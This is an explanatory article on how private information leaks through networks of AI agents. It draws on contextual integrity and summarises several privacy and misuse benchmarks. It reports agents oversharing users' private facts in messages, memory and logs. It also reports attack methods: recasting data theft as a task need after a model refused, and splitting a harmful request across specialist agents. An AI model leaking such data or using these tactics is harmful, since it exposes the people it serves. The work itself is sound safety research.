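# How information leaks through networks of AI agents, and why testing each agent alone does not show it

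## What does it mean for information to leak through a network of agents?

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf by calling software tools, keeping a memory and exchanging messages. An embodied agent, such as a home robot, senses and acts through a physical body. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Agents often work in groups. For example, one plans a task, another looks things up, and each passes on what the next one seems to need. Private information travels in these exchanges, and some of it leaks, meaning that it reaches a person, a company or another agent that has no permission to hold it.

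An agent that behaves well in its own safety test can still be part of a system that leaks information, so researchers have begun to study the connections between agents as well as the agents themselves. They rely on an idea of privacy that is about twenty years old, but most of their measurements date from 2025 and 2026. The measurements come mostly from simulated teams of software agents, few involve robots, and many have not yet passed peer review.

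### An example household

An invented household shows how such a leak happens. A home robot, R, serves its owner, O, and a guest, G, who is staying for the week. R sends data to M, a cloud endpoint (a remote server) that the robot's manufacturer runs. R also passes information to H, a software assistant that manages the household. H writes to a calendar agent, C, and C writes to D, a delivery company's agent. Agents that exchange messages or share memory are peer agents, so H is a peer of both R and C.

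An interaction graph shows each party as a point and each possible flow of information between parties as a link. Here R is linked to O, G, M and H, H is linked to C, and C is linked to D. Every link runs both ways, because whoever receives a message can answer it. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) uses a narrower graph that contains only the transfers a planned task calls for. The graph here also includes unplanned transfers that the system's connections allow.

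The private item is O's medication schedule, meaning which drugs O takes and when.

| Party | What it is | May it have the schedule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Owner | Yes | The schedule is O's own |
| R | Home robot | Yes | It reminds O to take each dose |
| H | Household assistant | Yes | It keeps track of doses and refills |
| G | Guest | No | O has not told G |
| M | Manufacturer's cloud | No | It can run the robot without it |
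| C | Calendar agent | No | It needs only free and busy times |
| D | Delivery company's agent | No | It needs only an address and a time slot |

Suppose that G asks at breakfast whether O will be free at eight, and R replies that O takes heart medication then. R has told G about medication that O had not mentioned to G. On another day, O asks H, through R, to arrange a parcel delivery. H asks C for a suitable slot and pastes in O's whole schedule so that C can avoid O's dose times. C finds a good slot, but it now holds the schedule and may copy it into the booking it sends to D. R also uploads its diagnostic logs to M every night, and these include a transcript of the morning's reminder.

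Wu and colleagues would class R's remark to G and its upload to M as direct disclosures, because the transfers themselves are improper. They call a proper transfer that leads to an improper recipient a transitive disclosure, and the route from R through H to C fits that definition. R broke no rule by giving H the schedule, so a check on that transfer alone would have passed it.

### Contextual integrity

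R says the same sentence to O every morning as a reminder and nobody objects, but it is a leak if R says it to G. This difference is hard to explain by sorting information into public and private, because the information is the same in both cases.

Researchers who work on agents mostly use a theory called contextual integrity, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for reasoning about such expectations. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of information ethics, proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) as a way to judge public surveillance such as closed-circuit television. She argued that information must be gathered and spread in ways that fit the norms of the setting it comes from. On this view, privacy means that information flows appropriately, not that it stays secret. People can therefore share information without any loss of privacy, as when lawyers share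 their credentials with clients or tenants give landlords details of their finances, both of which Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes as expected.

A norm of this kind has five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, who is the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes

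Consent is the most familiar transmission principle. Others include confidentiality, a legal requirement, a sale, and a judge's warrant. A flow respects the norm only if all five parameters fit, so changing any one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, people who would not mind their doctor sharing a health record with another doctor would object if the doctor sold it to a marketing company. Only the recipient and the transmission principle differ between the two flows.

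Nissenbaum uses the theory to answer the common defence that video cameras only film people whom anyone in the street can see. People in the street can see a passer-by who looks at them, but not someone watching through a camera, so the transmission principle has changed from reciprocal to one-way looking. She also cites two large survey experiments in which people's judgements depended on all five parameters, and descriptions that left one out could be read in different ways.

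In the household, the subject is always O and the type of information is always the medication schedule. R may tell O because O asked for reminders, and R may tell H so that H can order refills. No norm covers R telling G, although one would if G were a nurse whom O had hired. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, lists disclosure of one person's information to another among the privacy risks of social robots. It cites research by Dietrich and colleagues in which users' expectations depended on the relationship and on the type of information. *CONFIDANT* (2022) describes a controller for conversational robots that estimates how sensitive a remark is from cues such as its topic and the relationships involved. In a study with 95 participants, a robot with the controller did better on privacy-awareness and trustworthiness than one without it. Such a controller could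 stop R's remark at breakfast, but not H's message to C.

The theory also applies to cloud services. When a user delegates a task to a remote language model, *Need to Know* (2026) treats the model as the recipient and the needs of the task as the transmission principle. For example, M may need a recording of O's voice to interpret a command, but not a record of O's doses.

Purpose fits awkwardly into the five parameters. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not when requesting product support. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter because American health and financial privacy rules often refer to it, and Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. The addition seems necessary for agents because they reuse information from one task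 to the next, and permission to read an item for one task does not include permission to pass it on for another. An authorised recipient is therefore a party that may receive a given item for a given purpose.

### Who decides what is appropriate

Critics say that contextual integrity does not give definite answers. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) collects their objections, including James Rule's doubt that conscientious analysts with the same facts would reach the same conclusion. Diamantis adds that this lack of definite answers would favour companies in court, because they can pay for better arguments about a context's norms and purposes. For example, R's manufacturer could argue that full logs make the robot safer and so serve the purpose O bought it for.

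Experimenters avoid the problem by writing down the permissions in advance. Wu and colleagues give each test case a grid with a row for every item and a column for every recipient. The entry *Y*(*i*, *v*) is 1 if recipient *v* may have item *i* for its task, and 0 otherwise. The household's grid has a single row, with 1 for O, R and H and 0 for the rest. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) asked two specialists in each of four professional fields to rate which pieces of information a task required. Agreement was substantial, between 0.75 and 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a fair reply to Rule for hospitals and banks, where law and training have already settled many of the permissions. It is weaker support for claims about what a houseguest may know. Every measured leak rate depends on the grid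 used to calculate it.

### What counts as a leak

Item *i* leaks to party *v* when *i* arrives at *v* and the grid entry *Y*(*i*, *v*) is 0. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, also require that the recipient be able to recover the item. If R encrypts the schedule and M has no key, they do not count the upload as leakage because M learns nothing from it, even though it crosses a forbidden boundary.

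El Yagoubi and colleagues use "leak" more broadly. They start from data minimisation, the legal principle that even trusted parties should share only what a task requires, and they count a leak whenever a protected field appears somewhere the task did not require it. Suppose H asks R whether O is at home and R answers with the full medication schedule. H is allowed to have the schedule, so this is not a leak under a rule based on recipients, but it is under a rule based on minimisation. Leak rates measured under the two rules are therefore not directly comparable.

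Information can leak without causing harm. El Yagoubi and colleagues use "harm" only for actual access or exploitation by someone unauthorised, such as an attacker who reads the logs. If M stores O's schedule and no person or program ever opens the file, the schedule has leaked but O has not yet been harmed.

### Seven channels

A channel is any place where information leaves an agent's private context and becomes available to something else. Recent measurements use the seven channels listed in *AgentLeak*.

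| Channel | Example in the household |
|---|---|
| Final output | R's spoken answer to O or G |
| Messages between agents | H's request to C for a delivery slot |
| Tool inputs | The drug names H enters in a medicine database |
| Tool results | The dosing advice the database returns to H |
| Shared memory | A page of household notes that R and H both read and edit |
| Logs | The diagnostic record R uploads to M |
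| Files produced | A weekly medication plan that H saves as a document |

El Yagoubi and colleagues class shared memory and messages between agents as internal channels, because agents use them to coordinate inside the system. They class the other five as external, because they cross the system's boundary, where an operator can install conventional filters. O sees none of the internal traffic. If R tells O only that the parcel will come at ten, the answer appears to contain no leak, and O cannot know what H wrote to C.

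The channels also differ in how easily an investigator can detect a leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram note that private values in final outputs, messages and logs appear in ordinary prose, often paraphrased, so a search for the exact words will miss many of them. Tool inputs and shared memory tend to hold values in labelled fields. Only messages and reads from shared memory identify a recipient in the record. A log entry shows that the schedule left R but not who read it, so a rule about recipients is hard to apply to logs. Speech in a room raises the same difficulty, since R may address O while G is standing in the doorway.

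### Misrouting, extraction and inference

Misrouting happens when an agent forwards information to the wrong party during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. H's message to C is an example. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe the general pattern, in which a user gives a value to agent A, which is allowed to have it, and A completes its task by forwarding the value to agent B, which is not. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute such leaks to misconfiguration, the software's default behaviour, and overly helpful models.

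Extraction requires someone who wants the information. D might tell C that it cannot confirm a slot without knowing why O is unavailable at eight. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies this kind of recipient, an opponent whose interests conflict with the principal's and who probes for anything it can exploit. In the message record, extraction can look a lot like misrouting. In *Topology Matters* (2025), Liu, Cao and colleagues first told their attacking agent openly to steal personal data, but the model often refused. For their main experiments, they presented the same information-gathering as necessary for the shared task. An investigator who read only the resulting messages would see one cooperating agent asking another for details.

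When information leaks by inference, no message contains the secret. If G asks R about a pill box on the table and R says that it cannot discuss O's medication, G learns that O takes some. C can infer more from permitted data alone, since ten minutes blocked at eight every morning and evening suggest a routine. Nissenbaum retells Ruth Gavison's story of a party where a priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then arrives and says that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks can now identify the murderer, though neither man named him. *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls* (2025) describes the risk that a robot will combine several harmless inputs into one sensitive conclusion about its own user. Inference is much harder to count than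 forwarding. Ogundoyin and Ikram test for it separately, and their main figures cover only values that appear in the traffic word for word or in paraphrase.

### The shape of the network

All of these routes depend on who can pass information to whom. Liu and colleagues define a link from one agent to another to mean that the second observes the first's output, so information can move only along links. The pattern of links in an interaction graph is its topology. Experiments use a few standard topologies, which the table compares for seven agents with two-way links.

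| Topology | How the agents connect | Links | Longest route between two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent links to the next in a line | 6 | 6 steps |
| Ring | A chain whose two ends also link | 7 | 3 steps |
| Star | Every agent links only to one central hub | 6 | 2 steps |
| Tree | One root, two agents below it, and two more below each of those | 6 | 4 steps |
| Fully connected | Every agent links to every other | 21 | 1 step |

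Liu and colleagues call the ring a "circle" and the fully connected group "complete". They also test a star whose outer agents form a ring, so those agents can communicate without going through the hub. Ogundoyin and Ikram name their shapes after how the work is organised. Their coordinator with its workers is a star, their peer-to-peer group is fully connected, and their seven-agent hierarchy is the tree in the table.

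The household is also a tree. R is the centre of a star with O, G, M and H, and a chain runs from H through C to D. The only route from R to D passes through H and then C. If the delivery company's agent could also exchange messages with the robot to arrange when to open the door, the new link would complete a ring through R, H, C and D.

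## Why can agents that pass their safety tests alone still leak together?

A privacy test for a single agent puts one model in one situation and checks whether it discloses or withholds one item. In the household, R would pass if it gave the medication schedule to H and kept it from G. The test would not show what happens to the schedule once H has it.

### Testing one agent at a time

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped later privacy tests. ConfAIde tested models on privacy problems in four tiers, and GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time. PrivacyLens turned short descriptions of sensitive situations into step-by-step records of an agent at work. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) objected in *CIMemories* that such benchmarks usually involve very little information, often a single secret, whereas a real assistant accumulates memories of its user over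 many conversations.

Their own benchmark has ten invented users. Each has about 147 recorded facts, such as an income or a diagnosis, and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a bank loan. The model receives the facts, a task and a recipient, and writes one message. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then lists the facts that the message states in full.

The researchers used GPT-5, which they also tested, to decide which facts each message may contain. They asked it to answer as three kinds of person, who cared a great deal, moderately or very little about privacy, and kept a label only when all the answers agreed. A typical task had about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 with no label.

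Each model attempted every task five times. The main score is the share of a user's facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them. GPT-4o scored 14.8%, GPT-5 25.1% and Qwen-3 32B 69.1%. A model could score zero by writing nothing, so the researchers also measured completeness, the share of necessary facts that the messages contained. GPT-4o reached only 44%, compared with 57% for GPT-5. Many errors were in the details, such as the court's case number in a message telling an employer's benefits office about a divorce. Stricter privacy instructions reduced both GPT-5's violations and its completeness.

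*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports two problems with the data: many of the memories make sense only alongside other memories, and much of the public release has empty labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the empty labels may be those that Mireshghallah and colleagues left out on purpose.

Training can raise or lower these scores. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned for helpfulness can start to volunteer private details that a task does not need. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents a training method that kept a small model's violations below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the same model without it. A developer could therefore train an agent to do well on *CIMemories*, but the benchmark covers only single messages written without tools, so a good score would be little evidence of how the agent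 behaves among other agents.

### What changes in a network

In *CIMemories*, the recipient is an outsider with a stated role, such as a landlord or a loan officer. An agent in a team mostly writes to other agents, and H has some reason to treat C as a colleague that works for the same owner. To H, pasting in O's schedule is an ordinary way to ask for help. H also cannot predict where the information will go next, because C decides later what to write to D.

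Agents can also drop restrictions when they retell information. Suppose O mentions the heart medication to R "only so that you can order refills". R tells H that O takes heart medication at eight but leaves out the restriction. In terms of contextual integrity, the message keeps the type of information but loses the transmission principle. H might well respect the restriction if R included it, and would then pass a test that supplies the full context. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams in which each agent saw only its predecessor's output. It lists the gradual distortion of meaning as a risk of such handoffs but does not measure privacy.

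Peers can change what an agent treats as normal. Huang and colleagues found that a majority of agents could win a group decision even when the moderator started with the opposite view. An agent that watches its peers chat about their owners might likewise conclude that such talk is acceptable. Even if no agent says anything improper, fragments that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined.

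### Many small chances

A network also gives its agents more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose that every message has a 1% chance of leaking something and that the messages are independent, so that a leak in one does not affect the chance of a leak in another. An agent that sends 20 messages then leaks at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Six agents that send 20 messages each send 120 in total, and the probability of at least one leak is

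1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 0.70.

To bring this down to 1%, the chance per message would have to fall to about one in 12,000.

Assuming independence is unrealistic, because agents in a team often run on the same model and work from the same information. In an extreme case, the agents share a misunderstanding that affects 1% of tasks, and they leak in every message of those tasks and in no others. Each message still has a 1% chance of leaking, but the chance that a task produces any leak falls from 70% to 1%. The average stays at 1.2 leaks per task.

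Results from *CIMemories* suggest that real behaviour lies somewhere in between. After one attempt at each of 40 tasks, GPT-5 had improperly revealed 9.6% of the facts. If every fact had carried the same 9.6% risk on each attempt, five attempts would have revealed about 40% of them. GPT-5 revealed 25.1%, so some facts probably leaked repeatedly while others hardly ever did.

The calculation also applies to a single agent that sends 120 messages. A fair comparison between an agent and a team has to give both the same number of chances to leak.

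### A forum of 2,533 agents

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) studied privacy on a simulated social platform modelled on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that grew to more than two million accounts in early 2026. They based the personalities of their 2,533 agents on real Moltbook introductions and gave each agent an invented human owner with about 97 private facts. The agents, which ran on three sizes of GPT-5, browsed, posted, replied and voted in 124 communities for 25 simulated days. The researchers planted nothing to provoke disclosures.

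The agents wrote 111,209 posts and replies. GPT-5-nano compared each one with its author's private facts and flagged about 2,500, or a little over 2%. The rate by community ranged from under 2% where agents discussed memory and tools to over 16% where they introduced themselves.

Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that leakage is socially contagious. Replies leaked 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had leaked and 1.6% of the time when it had not, a ratio of eight. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 5.1 without explaining the difference.

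Much of this ratio could come from the topic of conversation. In a hypothetical forum where agents ignore one another, suppose 5% of replies appear in an introductions community, where 16% of replies leak, and the rest appear in communities where 1% leak. The overall leak rate is about 1.8%, the same as for replies in the simulation. Nearly half of leaking replies come from the introductions community, compared with about 4% of clean ones. If each reply appears in the same community as the one before it, it leaks about 8% of the time after a leak and about 1.6% of the time after a clean reply. Replies are therefore almost five times as likely to leak after a leak, although no agent has influenced another. Priyanshu and colleagues compare their result with the overall leak rate but do not report the ratio within each community, which would help to separate the effect of imitation from that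 of topic.

In a second experiment, one agent at a time entered a frozen copy of the platform, where it could read the existing posts and add its own, but no other agent was active. The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI and Google, with the ten users from *CIMemories* as owners. They left one version of the copy unchanged and planted posts in the other four. In these posts, fictitious agents casually discussed their owners, and the researchers added enough votes to put them at the top. The number of planted posts ranged from one on the whole platform to one in every community. The limit on each agent's tool calls ranged from 10 to 50, and most models leaked more as the limit rose. With 50 calls, several models leaked at rates of about 50 to 60%.

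Half of the runs in *Got a Secret?* (2026) included an instruction not to disclose private information. The instruction reduced GPT-5's leaking posts and replies from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. According to the abstract, leakage stayed above 37.8% even with such instructions. The project page gives this figure for "most models", which is more consistent with GPT-5's large improvement.

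### Are 19.95% and 45.30% comparable?

The best-known claim in *Got a Secret?* is that violations by OpenAI models rise from 19.95% on *CIMemories* to 45.30% in the social setting. The paper does not show how it calculated either figure. The first is exactly the average of the *CIMemories* scores for GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The second is far above the 2% found in the month-long simulation, so it probably comes from the frozen platform. If so, the two figures come from tests that differ in almost every respect.

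| | *CIMemories* | Frozen platform |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes | One message to a named recipient | Posts and replies on a forum |
| What the agent reads | Facts about its user | Facts about its user and other agents' posts, usually including planted ones |
| What the percentage counts | Facts about a user that leak at least once | Apparently, posts and replies that leak |
| How permission is decided | A label for each fact and task | The judge's view of each post |
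| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-nano |
| Other active agents | None | None |

The percentages can't be compared directly because they count different things. An agent that mentioned its owner's employer in every second post, and revealed no other personal fact, would score 50% on the frozen platform. *CIMemories* would count the same behaviour as one leaked fact out of more than a hundred, or less than 1%.

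The judge on the platform also saw each post without the thread around it, so it could not tell whether an agent had given its owner's name in reply to an invitation to introduce itself. Under contextual integrity, whether such a disclosure is a violation depends on that context. General identity was the most common type of leak in both experiments. Priyanshu and colleagues say that readers should treat their violation counts as an upper bound.

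No other agent was active on the frozen platform, so the 45.30% seems to describe a single agent reading a forum. Live peers, like those in Microsoft's test of a live agent platform, could also have replied to the agent and asked it for more information. The result is good evidence that a one-message test misses leaks that appear over a longer session. It is weak evidence about what a network adds, because nobody ran the same agents on the same forum with other agents' disclosures removed.

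### The same model alone and in a team

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, though for a different kind of harm. It starts from three benchmarks that measure whether a single agent will carry out a malicious user's request in tasks that involve using a web browser, writing code or operating a desktop computer. The researchers gave teams of agents the same tasks, with the same wording and scoring rules. They changed only how the agents divided the work and the tools, how they communicated and what they could remember.

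The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed. The hub of each star plans the work and delegates it to one executor or to specialists that each have some of the tools.

| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star with one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Star with two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
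| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Fully connected, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

Hagag and colleagues attribute the increases mainly to how a team splits up a request. A specialist told only to click a button or fill in a field has no sign that the request is harmful. In the fully connected browser team, every agent could see the whole request and refuse it, which may explain why that team completed fewer harmful tasks than the agent alone. The desktop results come from only 44 tasks, so 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven.

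GPT-4o's score as a single agent did not reliably predict its score in a team, which could be higher or lower. The effect of working in a team also differed between models. In the browser, Qwen3-VL's score rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, while GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, never exceeded 3%. GPT-5.4 also completed no harmful coding task in any arrangement.

These results are about misuse, and privacy could behave differently. The misuse tests involve a malicious user, whereas H leaks O's schedule while trying to help O. Hagag and colleagues' explanation would still apply to H, because an agent that sees only part of a task has less information to judge it by.

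### Secure components and insecure combinations

Computer scientists found a similar problem long before language models. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, a strict form of confidentiality. They divided a system's inputs and outputs into high ones, which are secret, and low ones, which anyone may see. A system has this property if changing the high inputs never changes the low outputs, so someone who sees only the low side learns nothing about the secrets. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that two systems can each keep secrets in this sense but fail to do so when connected.

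In a simplified example, two machines handle secret messages. At closing time, each publicly announces whether it has handled an odd or even number of messages. Each machine also sends a random number of secret dummy messages, which count towards its total, so its announcement alone reveals nothing about the real messages.

When the machines are connected so that each sends its dummies to the other, both totals include every dummy. If a customer gives one real message to the first machine, its total is one higher than the second machine's, so one announces "odd" and the other "even". Anyone who hears both announcements learns that a real message arrived.

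The failure depends on messages travelling in both directions. If the second machine sent its dummies somewhere else, they would appear only in its own total and would hide the difference. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives when the connections contain no feedback, and described a way to connect systems safely when there is feedback. Some other confidentiality properties, such as restrictiveness, survive connection in general.

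The result applies to language models only as a warning. It refutes the general rule that secure parts make a secure whole, but it does not show that networks of agents usually leak more than single agents. Its starting condition rarely holds for language models, because private text in a model's context can affect almost anything the model writes. For the same reason, the theorem of Zakinthinos and Lee does not establish that a one-way chain of language-model agents is safe. Noninterference also has only two levels, whereas in the household R may tell H about the medication but H may not tell C.

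### Weak models and weak tests

A sceptic could argue that the networks don't cause the leaks. To show that a network causes a leak, a study must first show that the same agents keep the information private in a matched test alone, and few studies do. All eight models in the main *CIMemories* results leaked at least 14% of the facts, so they hardly count as having passed. The models in that study and in *Got a Secret?* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.4's results on the browser and coding tasks support this view. The desktop tasks support it less, since Hagag and colleagues report that even strong models became more vulnerable there under simple delegation.

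The tests may also be weak. If a model writes one careful message but then leaks during 50 tool calls, a longer test could reveal the leak without any live peers. The frozen platform shows that researchers can find many such leaks by improving single-agent tests.

A matched privacy experiment would compare an agent working with live peers to one working alone that receives the information it needs from a fixed script. Both conditions would use the same model, private facts, permissions, judge and message limit. Hagag and colleagues come fairly close to this design in their study of misuse, but *Got a Secret?*, which studies privacy, does not.

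The objection is weaker when every agent follows the permissions it knows about. R can give H the schedule but leave out O's condition, so H passes the schedule to C. R will pass a test that checks only whether H may have the schedule, and H will pass a test that includes the condition. A stronger model might remember to attach the condition, but a researcher would see the omission only by following the schedule from R to H to C.

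## Where does information escape inside a team of agents when nobody is attacking?

When one agent hands work to another, it usually copies some private information along with the instructions, and the person who asked for the work does not see these copies.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a clinic asks a coordinating agent to book a follow-up appointment for a heart patient and to check that the patient's insurance is valid. The coordinator reads the patient's file, which also records a diagnosis of depression that neither job requires. The coordinator delegates the insurance check to a second agent, the worker. Both run on an orchestration framework, the software that passes messages, tasks and shared state among agents.

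| Step | Where the diagnosis ends up | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator delegates the check | In the message, because the coordinator pastes in the whole file | The worker |
| The worker queries the insurer's database | In a free-text field of the tool call | The insurer |
| The worker saves its result | In shared memory, in a summary of the case | Any agent that uses the memory, including on later tasks |
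| The framework records the run | In the log, along with the agents' reasoning | Engineers and the company that hosts the log |
| The coordinator answers the clinic | Nowhere, because the answer gives only a time and the words "insurance confirmed" | No one |

This example is invented, but El Yagoubi and colleagues report a similar case from an audit of real healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, while its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

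The copies can also outlast the task. If the patient later asks the clinic to delete the diagnosis, someone has to find it in the message history, the insurer's records, the shared memory and the log. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language-model agents, lists this kind of deletion as an open problem.

A final answer can also leak information, even if the agent sends it to the right place, when too many people can read it there. *PrivacyFlow* gives calendar descriptions and group threads as examples. If the coordinator wrote "discuss antidepressants" in the calendar entry, everyone who shares the clinic's calendar could read it.

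### A single assistant with tools

Some of these copies appear even without a second agent. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) gave an assistant access to a fictional user's email, calendar, contacts and files, and set it 62 tasks. In one task, the user, Emma, asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is sick. The assistant checks her calendar for meetings she will miss, and the calendar also returns a fertility consultation. The paper counts a violation whenever unnecessary sensitive information passes from one party to another, so the calendar's reply counts even if the assistant never mentions the consultation to the manager.

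In tests of seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the final output leaked information in 24 to 40% of tasks, depending on the model, but 82 to 94% of tasks had a violation at some stage.

The design of the benchmark explains part of this gap. The researchers placed sensitive items where a careless assistant would come across them, and most violations occurred when Emma included too much in her instruction or a tool returned too much. An assistant cannot prevent its user from oversharing, and it can narrow a query only if the tool allows that. The high figures therefore reflect tools that return everything as much as the models' judgement. They also depend on how the researchers detected violations. With GPT-5, a keyword search found violations in 53% of tasks, while a language-model judge found them in 82%.

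### A thousand scenarios

*AgentLeak* measures the private data that agents copy to each other. It has 1,000 scenarios, with 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task and a "vault" of private fields. The median vault contains 29 fields, of which the task requires 3. Half of the scenarios involve no attacker, and the other half include attacks such as poisoned documents and compromised tools.

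El Yagoubi and colleagues ran five models on every scenario, first as a single agent and then as a team of one coordinator and one worker. After discarding 21 incomplete records, they had 4,979 pairs of runs. They checked final outputs, messages between agents and shared memory in all of the team runs, but tool inputs and logs only in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. For tool results and files, they offer only a demonstration in which each model ran once in a deliberately flawed investment application.

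The researchers looked for leaks in three passes:

- A text search looked for unique marker strings that they had planted in the vaults.
- Pattern matching looked for items with a recognisable format, such as social security numbers and card numbers.
- A small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, looked for paraphrases, such as "Account balance exceeds $50,000" in place of the exact balance.

The language model scored each passage, and a score above 0.72 counted as a leak. The researchers chose this threshold using 200 passages labelled by a specialist. On another 1,000 passages, the first two passes together found only 18% of leaks, while all three found 93% and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean passages. An expert reviewed 100 detections from the main experiment and agreed that 94 were leaks.

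The table shows the percentage of runs in which at least one protected field leaked.

| Channel | Single agent | Team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2 | 27.2 |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8 |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7 |
| Any of the three | 43.2 | 68.9 |

The team's final outputs leaked less often than the single agent's. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that the coordinator's more structured instructions may have made its answers less wordy. The increase in the bottom row, from 43.2% to 68.9%, comes entirely from the two extra channels. The comparison shows that messages between agents are a large additional source of leaks. But it leaves out the tool inputs and logs that a single agent also produces when it uses tools, so it doesn't show that a team leaks 1.6 times as much as one agent overall.

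Attackers made little difference to these rates. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with ordinary delegation and no attacker, 70.6% of runs with a weak attacker and 66.3% of runs with a strong one.

The paper contradicts this elsewhere. In a smaller test of four orchestration frameworks without attacks, messages leaked only 28 to 35% of the time, and the researchers attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its attacks. The 69.3% rate is inconsistent with that explanation. The two tests probably differ in their tasks or setup, so neither rate is a good estimate for agent teams in general.

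All five models tested, which are now old, leaked information more often in messages than in final outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, at 28.1% for messages and 3.3% for outputs. A model's leak rate in outputs did not reliably predict its rate in messages. GPT-4o-mini's outputs leaked more than twice as often as GPT-4o's (41.2% against 17.2%), but their messages leaked at almost the same rate (75.3% and 76.8%).

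In the smaller sample, agents put protected information into tool inputs in 62 to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Logs contained protected information even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tool inputs and 85% for logs. The log rate was higher because logs include the model's reasoning about information it then decided not to send.

### What an audit of final outputs misses

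Many privacy tests inspect only the final output, a practice *AgentLeak* argues against. It reports that internal channels leak at 2.1 times the rate of final outputs and that output-only audits miss 41.7% of violations. Ogundoyin and Ikram use these two figures to summarise the paper's case, but each needs some explanation.

El Yagoubi and colleagues got the first figure by averaging the leak rates for messages and shared memory, which gives 57.8%, and dividing by the 27.2% rate for final outputs. Taken separately, messages leaked 2.5 times as often as final outputs, and shared memory leaked 1.7 times as often.

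The second figure is a percentage of all runs, not of violations. In 2,076 of the 4,979 team runs, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory leaked. Only 68.9% of runs leaked at all, so the share of leaking runs that an output-only audit would miss is

41.7 / 68.9 ≈ 61%.

The audit gap is therefore larger than the usual summary suggests, and it varied by field, from 24.6% of all runs in corporate work to 62.4% in healthcare. An audit of messages alone would have done much better, because almost every run with a leak had one in its messages. Messages leaked information in 68.8% of runs, and at least one of the three channels did in 68.9%.

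These calculations rely on *AgentLeak*'s rule of data minimisation, which counts the worker's copy of the diagnosis as a leak even if the clinic trusts the worker. El Yagoubi and colleagues define the rule's scope inconsistently. Their formal definition exempts the fields that a task requires, but a table of definitions treats everything in the vault as forbidden in internal channels. If the detector followed the table, some of the 68.8% would be messages the worker needed.

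*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by giving every item two labels. One states whether the task requires the item, and the other lists the people who may see it. The 265 scenarios involve colleagues who share a system of agents. For example, an agent that schedules a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the employee has a medical appointment. Human annotators who labelled items themselves agreed with the benchmark on relevance in 86.5% of cases and on visibility in 80.6%.

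The same design can do well on one label and badly on the other. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, giving agents a memory helped them leave out information that a task did not require, but it also exposed more information to the wrong teammates. Agents were more likely to pass on inappropriate information when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly unrelated. This fits the clinic example, where a diagnosis looks more relevant to an insurance check than the patient's holiday plans do.

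Every task in *PiSAs* has a solution that respects both labels, so agents never need to leak information to finish the work. *MAGPIE*, a 2025 benchmark of 200 collaborative tasks, instead makes private information essential to success. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, again without an attacker. Agents in *MAGPIE* must decide how much to reveal, so some of their leaks may reflect a difficult trade-off rather than carelessness.

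An auditor has to look inside the system to find leaks of either kind. *Agents That Know Too Much* recommends monitors that inspect queries, tool inputs, memory writes and messages between agents as well as the output. However, a monitor that stores everything it inspects creates another copy of the private information.

### Following one item through seven channels

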